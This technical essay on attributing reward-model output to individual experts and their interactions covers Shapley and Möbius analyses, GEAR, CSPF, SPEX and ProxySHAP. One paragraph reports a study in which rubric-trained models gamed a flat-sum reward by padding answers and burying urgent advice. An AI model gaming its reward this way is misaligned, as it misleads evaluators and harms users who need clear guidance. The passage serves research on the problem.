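The two models agree only when all the experts are active or none are. Expert 1 alone yields 0 points in one model and 3 in the other, and removing it from the full set leaves 2 and 6 points, respectively. A developer who has only the Shapley values can't tell which of these results to expect.

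We can construct more such models by giving any two experts a joint effect of c points and lowering what each produces alone by c/2. The Shapley value splits the joint effect equally between them, so each expert's Shapley value stays the same.

A value function for n players has 2ⁿ − 1 free values, but a credit rule returns only n numbers (*Induced Representations in Cooperative Games with Homogeneous Groups of Players*, 2026). Shapley values therefore leave 7 − 3 = 4 quantities undetermined for three experts, 26 for five, and 524,268 for ArmoRM's 19 objectives. No other linear rule that gives one number per expert leaves fewer undetermined, and only the full set of Möbius coefficients determines the model.

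Shapley values may reveal little about the individual factors of a product. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a product of d features in which every feature gets 1/d of the output, whatever its own value. The same happens when a gate weight is multiplied by a score contrast, if both count as zero when absent. A weight of 0.6 and a contrast of 2 give a product of 1.2, so the gate and the expert get 0.6 points each. They get the same split from a weight of 0.1 and a contrast of 12.

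### Preconditions, vetoes, substitutes and exclusive-or

Experts can depend on each other in several ways, each with its own pattern of Möbius coefficients. One expert is a precondition for another if the second adds nothing without the first, as grounding is for citations. An expert has a veto if it can cancel what another has awarded. Two experts are substitutes if either is enough. An exclusive-or is rarer. For example, if a question has two defensible answers and a separate expert checks for each, an evaluator might give a point for committing to either answer but nothing for asserting both.

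The table shows the simplest version of each, with effects of 1 point.

| Pattern | 1 alone | 2 alone | Both | m(1) | m(2) | m(12) | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 is a precondition for 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5, 0.5 |
| Each is a precondition for the other | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 2 vetoes 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| Substitutes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
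| Exclusive-or | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0, 0 |

Two experts that produce a reward only together get the same Shapley values as two that can each produce the full reward alone. In the exclusive-or case, both values are zero, although either expert alone produces a point and removing either from the pair raises the reward by a point. The pair's coefficient is −1 for both a veto and a pair of substitutes, so only the experts' individual coefficients distinguish the two cases.

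With more experts, some patterns involve interactions only between pairs, while others also involve larger groups. A veto over a plain sum creates negative coefficients only for pairs that include the vetoing expert. Three substitutes have coefficients of 1 for each expert, −1 for each pair and 1 for the trio. An exclusive-or that equals 1 when an odd number of three experts are active has coefficients of 1 for each expert, −2 for each pair and 4 for the trio. Because the trio has the largest coefficient, a summary limited to pairs would be badly wrong.

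Whether a rule looks like a precondition or a veto also depends on how the model treats the missing score when an expert is removed. Suppose a model gives 3 points for the content of an answer only if the answer passes a safety criterion. If a missing safety score counts as a fail, the content experts add 0 points to a safe answer without the safety expert and 3 with it, so safety is a precondition. If a missing score counts as a pass, the safety expert has no effect on safe answers and takes 3 points from unsafe ones, so it acts as a veto that a researcher who tests only safe answers will never see.

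Some working reward models contain vetoes. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* sets the whole reward to zero if an answer fails a single essential criterion, so that strong results on additional criteria cannot make up for the failure. An answer may partly meet one essential criterion, but the reward is also zero if it only partly meets two. If removing a criterion means counting it as fully met, neither shortfall causes the zero by itself, so the veto is attributed to the two together. *V-Rubrics* (2026) uses a similar rule for models that answer questions about images. A confirmed violation of a "pitfall" criterion, which names an error to avoid, cancels the credit for the final answer and for every positive criterion.

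### How GEAR represents a precondition

Lv and colleagues designed GEAR, a rule for combining rubric criteria when some are preconditions for others. An AI judge scores an answer on each criterion from 0 to 1, so each criterion acts as an expert. Before training, a language model uses only the question and the rubric to link parent criteria to the child criteria that depend on them, so the links are the same for every answer to that question.

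If an answer fails the parent criterion, the child criterion keeps only a fraction L of its credit. L is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for an activation link, where the parent determines whether the child applies. For example, a penalty for recommending a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy applies only if the patient is pregnant.

GEAR treats the parent's score as the probability that the parent criterion holds. With probability p_parent the child keeps its full score, and otherwise it keeps the fraction L. For a child with weight w and a single parent, the expected contribution is

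w · p_child · [p_parent + (1 − p_parent) · L] = w · p_child · [L + (1 − L) · p_parent].

(GEAR then divides the sum over all criteria by the total positive weight, which only changes the scale.) Multiplying out gives two parts:

w · L · p_child + w · (1 − L) · p_child · p_parent.

If removing a criterion sets its score to zero, these are the Möbius coefficients of the child alone and of the pair. With L = 0.2, four fifths of the child's weight depends on the parent's score. A child with a weight of 5 and a score of 0.9 contributes 0.9 points alone. The joint part adds 3.6 points if the parent scores 1, 1.8 if it scores 0.5 and nothing if it scores 0. A flat weighted sum would give the child 4.5 points in all three cases.

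The Shapley value assigns the parent half of the joint part, in addition to the credit from the parent's own weight. The priority-aware rule from Lee, Liu and colleagues would assign the entire joint part to the child.

About 30% of the dependent criteria have more than one parent, and GEAR multiplies the parents' factors. If a child has two parents that are strong prerequisites and the answer meets all three criteria, 4% of the child's credit comes from the child alone, 16% from its pairing with each parent, and 64% from all three together, so a complete list of pair effects would miss most of the credit.

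GEAR covers only part of the table above. An unmet parent can reduce a child's contribution but never increase it, so the rule can't represent substitutes or mutually exclusive criteria, as Lv and colleagues acknowledge. A language model also chooses the links, and some may be wrong. Two annotators checked 180 of them and found 91.7% valid, but they didn't look for missing links.

### What happens when a model trains on joint credit

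Lv and colleagues trained language models with three rules that differed only in how they combined the criterion scores. Hard gating uses the same links as GEAR but turns each parent's score into a yes or no, and a no removes all the child's credit. The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B. HealthBench scores medical conversations against rubrics written by physicians, and the average also includes writing and legal reasoning.

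| Rule | HealthBench | Average of three benchmarks | Unlicensed credit | Licensed credit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat sum | 56.7 | 66.4 | 0.0922 | 1.00 |
| Hard gating | 54.6 | 64.0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| GEAR | 62.9 | 72.6 | 0.0032 | 0.27 |

Credit is unlicensed when the child scores at least 0.5 but its parent doesn't. In these cases, a flat sum gave the child an average of 9.2% of the rubric's positive points, while GEAR gave it 0.3%. The last column shows how much of its score the child keeps when both child and parent score at least 0.5.

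GEAR's figure of 0.27 is oddly low. By the formula above, a child keeps at least half its score when its only parent scores 0.5 or more, unless GEAR has also discounted the parent. A large loss would have to come from chains of links and extra parents. On 300 human-labelled cases, GEAR kept 0.65 of the licensed credit, which fits the formula better, and hard gating kept 0.23. Unlicensed credit in those cases fell from 0.082 to 0.010.

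The gain depends on linking the right criteria. With links rewired at random, the HealthBench score was 55.8, slightly below the flat sum, so reducing credit at random doesn't help. Writing each condition into the text of the child criterion and then using a flat sum raised the three-benchmark average to 69.9, achieving more than half of GEAR's improvement. This also changes the attribution, because the dependence is now part of the child's own score. The criteria look additive and the child gets all the credit, although the judgment still involves both conditions.

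Hard gating does worse than no gating because the judge makes mistakes. Consider again the child worth 4.5 points, with a strong prerequisite and a yes-or-no cutoff of 0.5. Hard gating awards 4.5 points if the judge scores the parent at 0.55 and nothing if it scores the parent at 0.45, while GEAR awards 2.88 and 2.52. With hard gating, a small error by the judge can therefore erase credit that the answer deserved, and the model in training learns from that error.

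A sensitivity test suggests that the yes-or-no step causes much of the drop in hard gating's average. Lv and colleagues strengthened GEAR's discounts until L was 0.13 for weak prerequisites and nearly 0 for strong ones, but kept the graded scores. The average fell from 72.6 to 68.0, still above the flat sum's 66.4. Hard gating, which discounts almost as strongly but does not use the grades, averaged 64.0.

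GEAR's gains on HealthBench may not mean that its answers are better overall. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-4B on a flat sum raised its score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. On separate criteria from physicians, which training hadn't used, the score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model wrote four times as much and often buried the key advice. In one case, the instruction to call an ambulance came more than 2,000 characters into the answer. GEAR's main results also use question-specific criteria, so they can't rule out a similar fall. A blind comparison is more reassuring, as people preferred GEAR's answers to the flat sum's in 72.9% of the pairs that weren't ties. However, they were judging how well the answers fitted the rubric, not medical accuracy.

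*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a remedy, ProRubric, that relies even more heavily on joint credit. It sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all of its criteria. Each group also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that acts as a veto. Meeting one more criterion therefore raises the expected reward in proportion to the chance that the answer also meets the rest of the group. In a group of three, if the answer meets each of the other two criteria half the time, independently, meeting the third adds a quarter of the group's weight on average. ProRubric scored 35.0 on the question-specific criteria and 36.8 on the held-out ones. The held-out score is 10.8 points above the flat sum's but still far below the untrained model's.

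Tests on edited answers show why a flat sum encourages padding. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the flat reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changes it. When the researchers grouped the same criteria without rewording them, just naming an item no longer raised the reward.

All-or-nothing groups help in ProRubric, even though hard gating hurt in GEAR. One likely reason is that ProRubric's judge gives one verdict on a whole group, so errors on separate criteria don't multiply. If a judge scored five met criteria separately and was right about each 90% of the time, independently, all five would pass only 59% of the time. But with a single verdict, the criteria in a group have no scores of their own, so a developer can assign credit only to the group as a whole.

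### Fusing experts before they produce scores

A neural network that merges experts can learn dependence between them that nobody specified, unlike a rubric, where the dependence is written down. *CSPF* describes a reward model built from three existing ones: Skywork (a strong general model), OffsetBias (meant to resist common biases) and ArmoRM. Their parameters stay frozen. For each answer, a fusion network extracts two parts from each expert's internal representation, one meant to capture what the experts share and the other what is specific to that expert. It combines all six parts with the experts' ordinary scores to compute one reward.

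The researchers trained the fusion network on LM-Arena, a collection of people's choices between chatbot answers, and also tested it on PPE, a set of human preferences it hadn't trained on. The figures are the percentages of pairs ranked correctly.

| Model | LM-Arena | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three experts' scores | 56.5 | 58.9 |
| Skywork alone, unchanged | 60.4 | 60.2 |
| Skywork alone, with a trained adapter | 66.8 | 61.2 |
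| All three, fused by CSPF | 68.0 | 61.7 |

Fusion beats averaging by 11.5 points on LM-Arena, but little of that comes from combining experts. Averaging does 3.9 points worse than Skywork alone because the other two experts are weaker. Training a small network, or adapter, on Skywork's representation improves on Skywork alone by 6.4 points, because the adapter learns from LM-Arena choices, which were used only to rescale the averaged scores. The remaining 1.2 points are the gap between one adapted expert and three fused ones, and on PPE that gap is 0.5. This comparison is imperfect because the adapter trained for one pass through the data and CSPF for three.

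Some of the gain probably comes from the extra experts. With the same fusion design, accuracy rose from one expert to two and again to three, then fell when the researchers added specialists in areas such as mathematics and code. But this doesn't show that the experts interact, because a model that trained one adapter per expert and added the three outputs might do equally well. The published comparisons don't include such a model, which would be the natural baseline for attributing the gain to joint judgment.

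To see which experts the fused model uses, the researchers calculated exact group Shapley values, treating everything that comes from one expert as a single player. They ran all eight coalitions for each answer and replaced the absent experts' inputs with averages from the training data. They then converted the values into shares:

share of expert k = |φₖ| / Σ |φⱼ|, summed over the three experts.

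In a sample of 200 answers, Skywork usually had the largest share, but OffsetBias or ArmoRM had a larger share on some answers. The researchers see this as a sign that the fusion adapts to each case. But the variation isn't evidence of interaction, because the shares in an additive model also change when the experts' scores change.

The shares use absolute values, so they omit the signs of the Shapley values. Values of 2, −1 and 1 give the same shares as 2, 1 and 1, although one expert lowers the reward in the first case. Joint effects can't be identified from the shares either, because the Shapley values have already divided them equally. The shares also describe single answers, not the choice between two. If the values are 2, 1 and 1 for answer A and 2, 0 and 0 for answer B, Skywork's share is 50% for A and 100% for B, but it contributes nothing to the model's preference for A because its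 value is the same for both.

Most of this would be easy to fix. The calculation already uses the outputs of all eight coalitions, and those outputs also determine the Möbius coefficients of the three pairs and the trio. Publishing these coefficients for the difference between two answers would show how much of a preference is joint and would require no model runs beyond those for each answer.

### Testing whether two groups of experts separate

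A developer may want to know whether two groups of experts work independently, for instance to study or replace them separately. The groups are independent if the value of every coalition equals the value of its members from the first group without the second, plus the value of its members from the second group without the first. Equivalently, the Möbius coefficient is zero for every set with members from both groups.

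*Cut Rank of Coalitional Value Tensors Counts Cross-Cut Harsanyi Interactions* (Katar, 2026) proves a result that can be used to show that two groups of experts don't separate. The values form a table with a row for each coalition of one group and a column for each coalition of the other. The table's rank is the smallest number of patterns that can be scaled and added to build every row. If the groups separate, every row is the same pattern plus a constant, so two patterns are enough. A rank above 2 therefore proves that the groups don't separate.

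As an invented example, suppose that each of four experts adds 1 point, and that experts 1 and 3 add 1 more point together.

| Active experts | Neither 3 nor 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither 1 nor 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Without the joint point, each row would be the top row plus a constant, and the rank would be 2. The joint point raises it to 3. More generally, Katar proves that the rank of this table is at least the rank of the table of Möbius coefficients that cross between the groups, and at most 2 more. The rank of the first table is therefore within two of the number of independent patterns of interaction between the groups.

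A low rank doesn't prove that the groups contribute separately. If four experts produce a point only when all are active, the table has a single non-zero entry and a rank of 1, although the whole output is joint. If each expert doubles the result, so that a coalition of k experts produces 2ᵏ − 1 points, every Möbius coefficient is non-zero but the rank is 2. The test also can't detect joint output when one of the groups is a single expert, because the table then has only two rows. It therefore can't be used on any model with three experts, including CSPF. A vote that needs three of five experts fails the test for separation, with a rank of 3 when the groups have two and three members.

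With a complete table, a simpler check is fully reliable. If the empty coalition has a value of 0, the groups separate exactly when every entry equals the sum of the first entry in its row and the first entry in its column. The rank is more useful when a model has too many experts to list every coalition. Methods that store the values in compressed form need more space as the rank grows, so the rank helps in judging whether a compact approximation could describe such a model.

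Real measurements contain errors, which usually make the rank as large as the table allows and the remainders slightly different from zero. A graded measure is then more informative. Katar also defines a cross-cut share, which is zero exactly when the groups separate. Choose a coalition at random, with each one equally likely, and fit its value as closely as possible by adding one number for the active members of one group and another for those of the other. The share is the fraction of the variance that remains unexplained. Unlike the rank, it works with a single expert on one side. For the example with citations, grounding and clarity, the shares are:

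| Expert separated from the other two | Cross-cut share |
|---|---|
| 1 (citations) | 27.2% |
| 2 (grounding) | 25.6% |
| 3 (clarity) | 3.7% |

Clarity works almost independently, while citations and grounding clearly don't. But the share is an average over all coalitions, so a small share can hide a difference that matters in the complete model. For example, clarity has a Banzhaf value of 2.25 but adds 4 points when both other experts are active.

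Katar measured the share in six language models that classified film reviews, with the 12 words of each sentence as the players. Because the players were words rather than experts, the figures are only a rough guide to what a reward model might show. Splitting the sentences in the middle gave median shares of 14 to 25%. In all six models, the median was higher for sentences containing a negation. However, with 12 sentences of each kind, the difference was statistically significant in only two models, and in none after correction for multiple tests.

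## Which attributions predict what happens when experts are removed?

Katar's cross-cut share measures how much of the variation between coalitions remains unexplained when two groups of experts are treated as separate. A similar calculation can grade any attribution. We start from a base value, add the scores of all the experts and groups of experts that are still active, and compare the total with the model's actual output. If v̂(S) is the prediction for coalition S, its faithfulness is

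R² = 1 − Σ μ(S) · (v(S) − v̂(S))² / Σ μ(S) · (v(S) − v̄)², with both sums over all coalitions.

Here μ(S) is the weight of coalition S, and v̄ is the average value under the same weights. An R² of 100% means every prediction is exact. At 0%, the attribution does no better than predicting the average for every coalition, and below 0% it does worse. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition with equal weights for all coalitions.

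### Three lists of scores for one model

The next table shows the reward predicted for every coalition from the leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf scores in the example with citations (expert 1), grounding (2) and clarity (3). Leave-one-out predictions start from the full reward of 9 and subtract the scores of the missing experts. Shapley predictions start from 0 and add the scores of the experts present. Banzhaf predictions do the same from −1.5, the base value that gives them the smallest error.

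| Active experts | Actual value | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −9 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 3 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | 3.5 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 2 | −5 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 and 2 | 5 | 5 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 2 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 6.75 |
| R², equal weights | | −124% | 28.0% | 72.6% |

Leave-one-out has by far the worst R² because it subtracts joint effects more than once when several experts are missing, but it exactly predicts the effect of removing any single expert. A developer who plans to remove only one expert will never create the first four coalitions in the table, so the right weights for those coalitions are zero. With those weights, leave-one-out scores 100%.

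The Banzhaf scores are the best additive fit when all coalitions count equally, so no set of one score per expert can explain more than 72.6% of the variance in this model. But the Banzhaf scores predict 6.75 for the intact model instead of 9. The Shapley values must predict the empty and full coalitions exactly. Among additive fits that do, they have the smallest squared error on the other six coalitions, which have equal Shapley weights when there are three experts. Meeting this condition raises the total squared error from 17.5 to 46.

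### What pairs and trios add

With equal weights, the variance splits into one part for each group of experts. The part for group T is (B(T) / 2^|T|)², where B(T) is the group's Banzhaf interaction, or its Banzhaf value if T is a single expert. In our example, single experts account for 72.6% of the variance, pairs for 25.6% and the trio for 1.8%. Nearly all of the pairs' share comes from the pair of citations and grounding.

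The best fit with single and pair scores, which is Faith-Banzhaf at order 2, therefore explains 98.2% of the variance. Tsai and colleagues' Faith-Shap is the best fit under the Shapley weights, so it can never do better than Faith-Banzhaf on an equally weighted R². The table also includes the majority vote among three experts from the section on interaction indices.

| Scores | Citations example | Majority vote |
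|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 28.0% | 66.7% |
| Banzhaf values | 72.6% | 75.0% |
| Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | 95.3% | 33.3% |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | 97.7% | 66.7% |
| Faith-Banzhaf, order 2 | 98.2% | 75.0% |

Pair scores help a lot in the first model but not in the vote, because there every pair's Banzhaf interaction is zero and the remaining 25% of the variance comes from the interaction among all three experts.

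R² can be high, and the cross-cut share small, even when a joint effect matters in the intact model. In the citations example, the trio's joint effect produces 3 of the 9 points but less than 2% of the variance, because only one coalition in eight contains all three experts.

An index with a low R² can still suit its own purpose. Shapley-Taylor scores 33% on the majority vote because it predicts 1/3 for each pair when the true value is 1, but its purpose is to describe how the output first builds up from nothing. The Shapley interaction index has an R² of −160% in the citations example, but its scores aren't meant to be added up. R² is a fair test when someone intends to use an attribution to predict what happens when experts are removed.

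### When a full table is cheap

Whether a developer needs to estimate these scores depends on where the experts sit in the model. In ArmoRM and in Wang and colleagues' models, the experts are linear heads, small final layers that each turn the same internal representation into a score. The shared language model, or backbone, runs once per answer. The developer can then store the experts' scores and gate weights and use them to calculate the reward for every coalition.

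Twenty such experts have 1,048,576 coalitions, and an ordinary computer can turn their values into Möbius coefficients in seconds, with about ten million subtractions. With 30 experts, the table of values has over a billion entries and needs more than 8 gigabytes, so about 20 is a comfortable limit. A fusion network like CSPF's takes more computation because it has to run again for each coalition, but the large models that supply its inputs don't have to be rerun.

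Removing an expert inside a network, however, changes the input to every later layer, so each coalition needs a new pass through the model. In an experiment described below, evaluating one coalition took 1.7 seconds on a fast graphics processor. At that speed, a full table for 20 components would take about three weeks, and each additional component would double the time.

### Reusing every sample

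The obvious way to estimate an interaction is to sample contexts and, in each one, run the model with every combination of the group's members present or absent. This takes four runs per context for a pair and eight for a trio, and every group needs its own runs. A method called maximum sample reuse avoids this by using the same runs for different groups.

Each run contributes to every Banzhaf score at once, because every coalition either includes or excludes each expert, and includes both, only one, or neither member of each pair. The Banzhaf value of citations is the average output of all coalitions with citations minus the average output of all coalitions without them, or 4 − 1.25 = 2.75. For the pair of citations and grounding, we add the average with both active (7) to the average with neither (1), then subtract the averages with only one of them (1 and 1.5), which gives 5.5. Shapley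 interactions reuse runs in the same way but with different weights. Fumagalli and colleagues extended the method to interactions in 2023 under the name SHAP-IQ.

The weakness of this estimate is that it can be noisy. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) points out that its variance grows with the square of the outputs themselves, not of the differences between them. This matters for reward models because their scores have no natural zero. For example, if we estimate the Banzhaf value of citations from 100 random coalitions, the standard error is about 0.7. If the model added 100 points to every reward, the standard error would be about 20, although no preference would have changed. A developer should therefore subtract a typical reward from every score before estimating.

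Interactions within larger groups are also harder to estimate. For Shapley interactions among n components, Thies and colleagues proved that the variance can grow in proportion to n^(|S|−1) for a group S of two or more. With 19 experts, moving from pairs to trios multiplies this bound by 19. Regression methods such as KernelSHAP-IQ are more accurate, but they fit a separate term for every group. With 96 components, there are 4,656 terms for single components and pairs alone, and the method needs enough model runs to estimate them all.

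### SPEX: finding the few groups that matter

SPEX avoids listing the groups by assuming that only a few of them matter and that these are small. It writes the model's output as a sum of parity terms. The term for group T has a fixed size, and its sign depends on whether an even or odd number of T's members are missing. (The size is the group's Banzhaf interaction divided by 2^|T|, as in the variance formula above.) The task is to find the few large terms among 2ⁿ possible ones. SPEX does this in four steps:

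1. It draws eight random sets of players and runs the model on all 256 combinations of them, switching a player on or off once for each chosen set that contains it. The 256 outputs can't separate all the terms, but they yield 256 sums, each of which mixes a different batch of terms. If large terms are rare, many of these sums contain just one.
2. It repeats the runs with certain players switched. A term changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the switched players, so each large term leaves a string of plus and minus signs that identifies its group. The researchers choose the switches from an error-correcting code of the kind used in digital communication, which recovers the right group even if noise has corrupted some of the signs.
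3. It does all this with three independent draws of random sets. Once it has identified a term in one draw, it can account for that term in the others, which often reveals further terms.
4. It adds up the terms it has found to form a surrogate, a simple formula that predicts the output for any coalition. Shapley, Banzhaf or Faith-Shap scores then follow from the formula without further model runs.

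With the researchers' settings, SPEX needs about 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂ n runs, or roughly 25,000 for 100 players and 38,000 for 1,000. By this formula, it needs more runs than a full table for any model with 13 or fewer players, so it isn't useful for a reward model with five experts. Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on language models, using the words or sentences of a text as players. SPEX reconstructed the outputs about 20% more faithfully than methods that give one score per input.

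### ProxySPEX and the attention heads of Llama

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number of runs by about a factor of ten. They noticed that important groups tend to contain smaller important groups. To measure this, they took the largest terms for a given output, removed one member at a time from each group, and checked whether the smaller group was also on the list. The smaller group was on the list more than 80% of the time in both a film-review task and an image-captioning task.

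Decision trees find such nested patterns well because they split on one player and then look for further splits within each branch. The method runs the model on random coalitions and trains a series of small trees on the outputs, each correcting the errors of those before it. It then reads the parity terms directly off the trees, keeps the largest, and optionally refits their sizes by regression. About 200 terms were enough to match the faithfulness of the full set. With n players, the researchers used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n runs. R² on new coalitions was about 15 to 25% higher than for LASSO, a regression that gives each player one score and favours scores of zero.

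The nested pattern isn't guaranteed. In the exclusive-or from the previous section, where either of two experts alone produces a point but both together produce none, each expert has a Banzhaf value of zero. All the variation comes from their interaction, so no first split improves the tree. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that their method performs worse when large groups matter but their smaller subsets don't.

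Their test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comes closest to a test on experts, though it used a language model. The players were attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. The researchers took three layers (96 heads) at a time from the beginning, middle or end of the network. The value of a coalition was the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about American history. They measured 5,000 random coalitions, which took about two and a half hours, and fitted both ProxySPEX and LASSO to the results. They then used each fitted formula to search for the best set of heads of a given size and tested the reduced model on the other 111 questions.

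The sets of experts that ProxySPEX chose gave higher accuracy than LASSO's at every size tested and in all three parts of the network. They also beat the best of 5,000 random sets. This is direct evidence that interactions help predict which experts a model can do without. The evidence is imprecise because, with 111 questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 65% is about 4.5 points.

The fitted formulas also showed more interaction between heads in later layers, especially between heads in the same layer. The removal rule may account for part of this. When the researchers silenced some of a layer's heads, they scaled up the rest in proportion, so each head's effect depended on how many others in its layer were active. Rescaling produces the same kind of coupling in a gated reward model. But the rule was the same in every layer, so it doesn't explain why the interactions grew with depth.

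### ProxySHAP: correcting the surrogate

ProxySPEX returns the interactions of its trees, which may differ from those of the model. ProxySHAP, which Thies and colleagues introduced in May 2026, tries to correct the difference. It trains trees on sampled coalitions, computes the trees' interactions exactly, then uses maximum sample reuse to estimate the interactions in the trees' errors. Because interaction indices are linear, adding the two results gives an estimate of the model's interactions.

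In the citations example, suppose the trees have learned that grounding is worth 1 point, clarity 2, and citations with grounding another 4, but have missed the overlap of −1 and the trio's 3 points. The Shapley values of this surrogate are 2 for citations, 3 for grounding and 2 for clarity. Adding the missing part's Shapley values of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 gives the correct 3, 3.5 and 2.5. The correction is much less noisy than maximum sample reuse alone because it starts from small errors instead of large outputs.

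The exact calculation is also faster than reading off parity terms, which can take time exponential in the depth of the trees. A coalition reaches a given leaf of a tree only if it contains certain players and lacks certain others, and each leaf's contribution to an interaction has a simple formula, so the time grows with the number of leaves.

On 32 datasets, the correction improved the estimates for single players, and for pairs when there were few players or many samples. For larger groups, it often added more noise than it removed. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 players. With 30 or more, they would use it only if the number of samples far exceeds n^(k−1), where k is the size of the largest group scored. In a test that explained how the image model CLIP matches pictures to captions, with 60 to 72 players, the correction made the calculation about ten times slower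 without improving the estimates.

| Method | Model runs for 96 players | What it relies on | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | 8 × 10²⁸ | Nothing | Exact |
| SHAP-IQ | Any number | Enough samples to average out the noise | Fast but inaccurate |
| SPEX | About 25,000 | A few small groups matter | About 20% more faithful than single scores |
| ProxySPEX | 1,300 to 5,100 | Important groups contain smaller important groups | As faithful as SPEX with a tenth of the runs |
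| ProxySHAP | Any number | Trees fit the outputs well | Smaller errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ across 54 datasets |

The error in the last row measures how far an estimated index is from its exact value, not how faithful the index is. The exact Shapley values in our example have no estimation error, yet they explain only 28% of the variance. In the last row's comparison, ProxySHAP's error was often lower by a factor of ten or more. Many of the models it explained were themselves made of trees, which may have favoured it, but it also led on neural networks.

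### Impossibility theorems

A more basic objection is that an attribution may carry no information about the user's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies questions such as whether raising an applicant's income slightly would raise a model's output. Its main theorem covers attributions that are complete and linear. An attribution is complete if its scores sum to the difference between the model's output and the average output over some baseline data. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get from its own function. Shapley values meet both conditions.

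The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature can take any value in an interval around its current one, and the baseline data include values in that interval but outside the small neighbourhood that the user asks about. Second, for each of the two behaviours the user wants to tell apart, the class of possible models includes every model that behaves that way within the neighbourhood and follows two linear pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks satisfy the second assumption.

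Under these assumptions, no test based on the attribution can beat random guessing in the worst case. If a test correctly identifies one behaviour at least 80% of the time for every model that has it, then for some models with the other behaviour it is correct at most 20% of the time. For any behaviour near the current value and any attribution score, the proof constructs a model that has both. With a single feature, for example, completeness fixes the score at the output minus the average output. We can shift that average by any amount by changing the function far from the current value, which leaves the behaviour nearby unchanged.

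A worst case may never occur in practice, so the researchers also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested how well attribution methods predicted whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Shapley values and a related method, Integrated Gradients, performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that examine only the model's behaviour near the input, such as the gradient, did better on some tabular datasets but not on images.

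The theorem doesn't carry over directly to the removal of experts. An expert that is either active or absent has only two states, so there is no interval around its current state and the first assumption fails. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the result to extend to discrete features, but only those with more than a few distinct values. The second assumption also fails for a weighted sum with a fixed gate, because the effect of a small change in an expert's score is its gate weight. If removed experts are zeroed, the Shapley value for this sum predicts the effect of every removal exactly.

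It may well apply to a fusion network. If the experts' scores are continuous inputs and the network is flexible enough, we can't infer from a positive Shapley value for the safety expert whether a slightly higher safety score would raise the reward.

The previous section's models with identical Shapley values lead to a similar conclusion about removals. Adding a joint effect of c points between two experts and lowering each one's individual effect by c/2 leaves their Shapley values unchanged, but removing either expert from the full set then lowers the reward by c/2 more. So if a model may contain arbitrary interactions, removing an expert with a Shapley value of zero can have any effect.

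Enouen and Liu (2025) state in *InstaSHAP* that, for input features, Shapley values are enough to answer every question about a class of models only if none of the models contains an interaction. Faith-Shap at order k is enough only if no interaction involves more than k features. They suggest training a model that is additive by design and checking whether it matches the original's accuracy. For a fused reward model, this would provide the additive baseline that CSPF's evaluation lacks. If the additive version did equally well, single scores would be much easier to trust.

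According to another theorem, in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are strongly correlated. The core of the proof, which has been checked by computer, needs only equally good models that disagree about the order of two features. A complete ranking has to put one of the two first, and a faithful ranking has to match each model's order, so the ranking changes from one model to the next and isn't stable. Two reward-model experts that score answers in nearly the same way could easily create this situation, because retraining may shift weight from one to the other.

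Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the question and then querying the model directly. For features, this can take many evaluations. In one of their examples, detecting whether a model is sensitive to any of ten features takes about 20,000. For experts, it is often easy, since a developer who wants to know what happens without the safety expert can run the model once without it. Attributions are worth computing when there are too many possible removals to try.

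### Coalitions the model never meets

Equal weights also make R² depend almost entirely on removals that a developer would probably not consider. ArmoRM's 19 objectives form 524,288 coalitions, of which only 191 are missing two or fewer objectives. Those 191 are probably the realistic cases, but they make up 0.04% of an equally weighted R². The rest are missing three or more objectives, usually about half of them. An attribution could therefore reach an R² of 99% and be wrong about every realistic change. A sparse gate widens the gap between the coalitions that R² measures and those that the model uses, because a model that always uses two experts at a time only ever runs coalitions of two.

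Enouen and Liu raise a related objection for input features. Replacing some features while keeping others can produce inputs unlike any real data, and an attribution based on them reflects the model's algebra more than the patterns in the data. They prefer to average over values that are plausible given the remaining features. Experts' scores are also statistically related, so a developer could replace a missing score with its expected value given the others. The removed expert would then still influence the result through what the other scores reveal about it. This makes the method suitable for measuring what an expert's score adds, but not for predicting what happens when someone deletes the expert.

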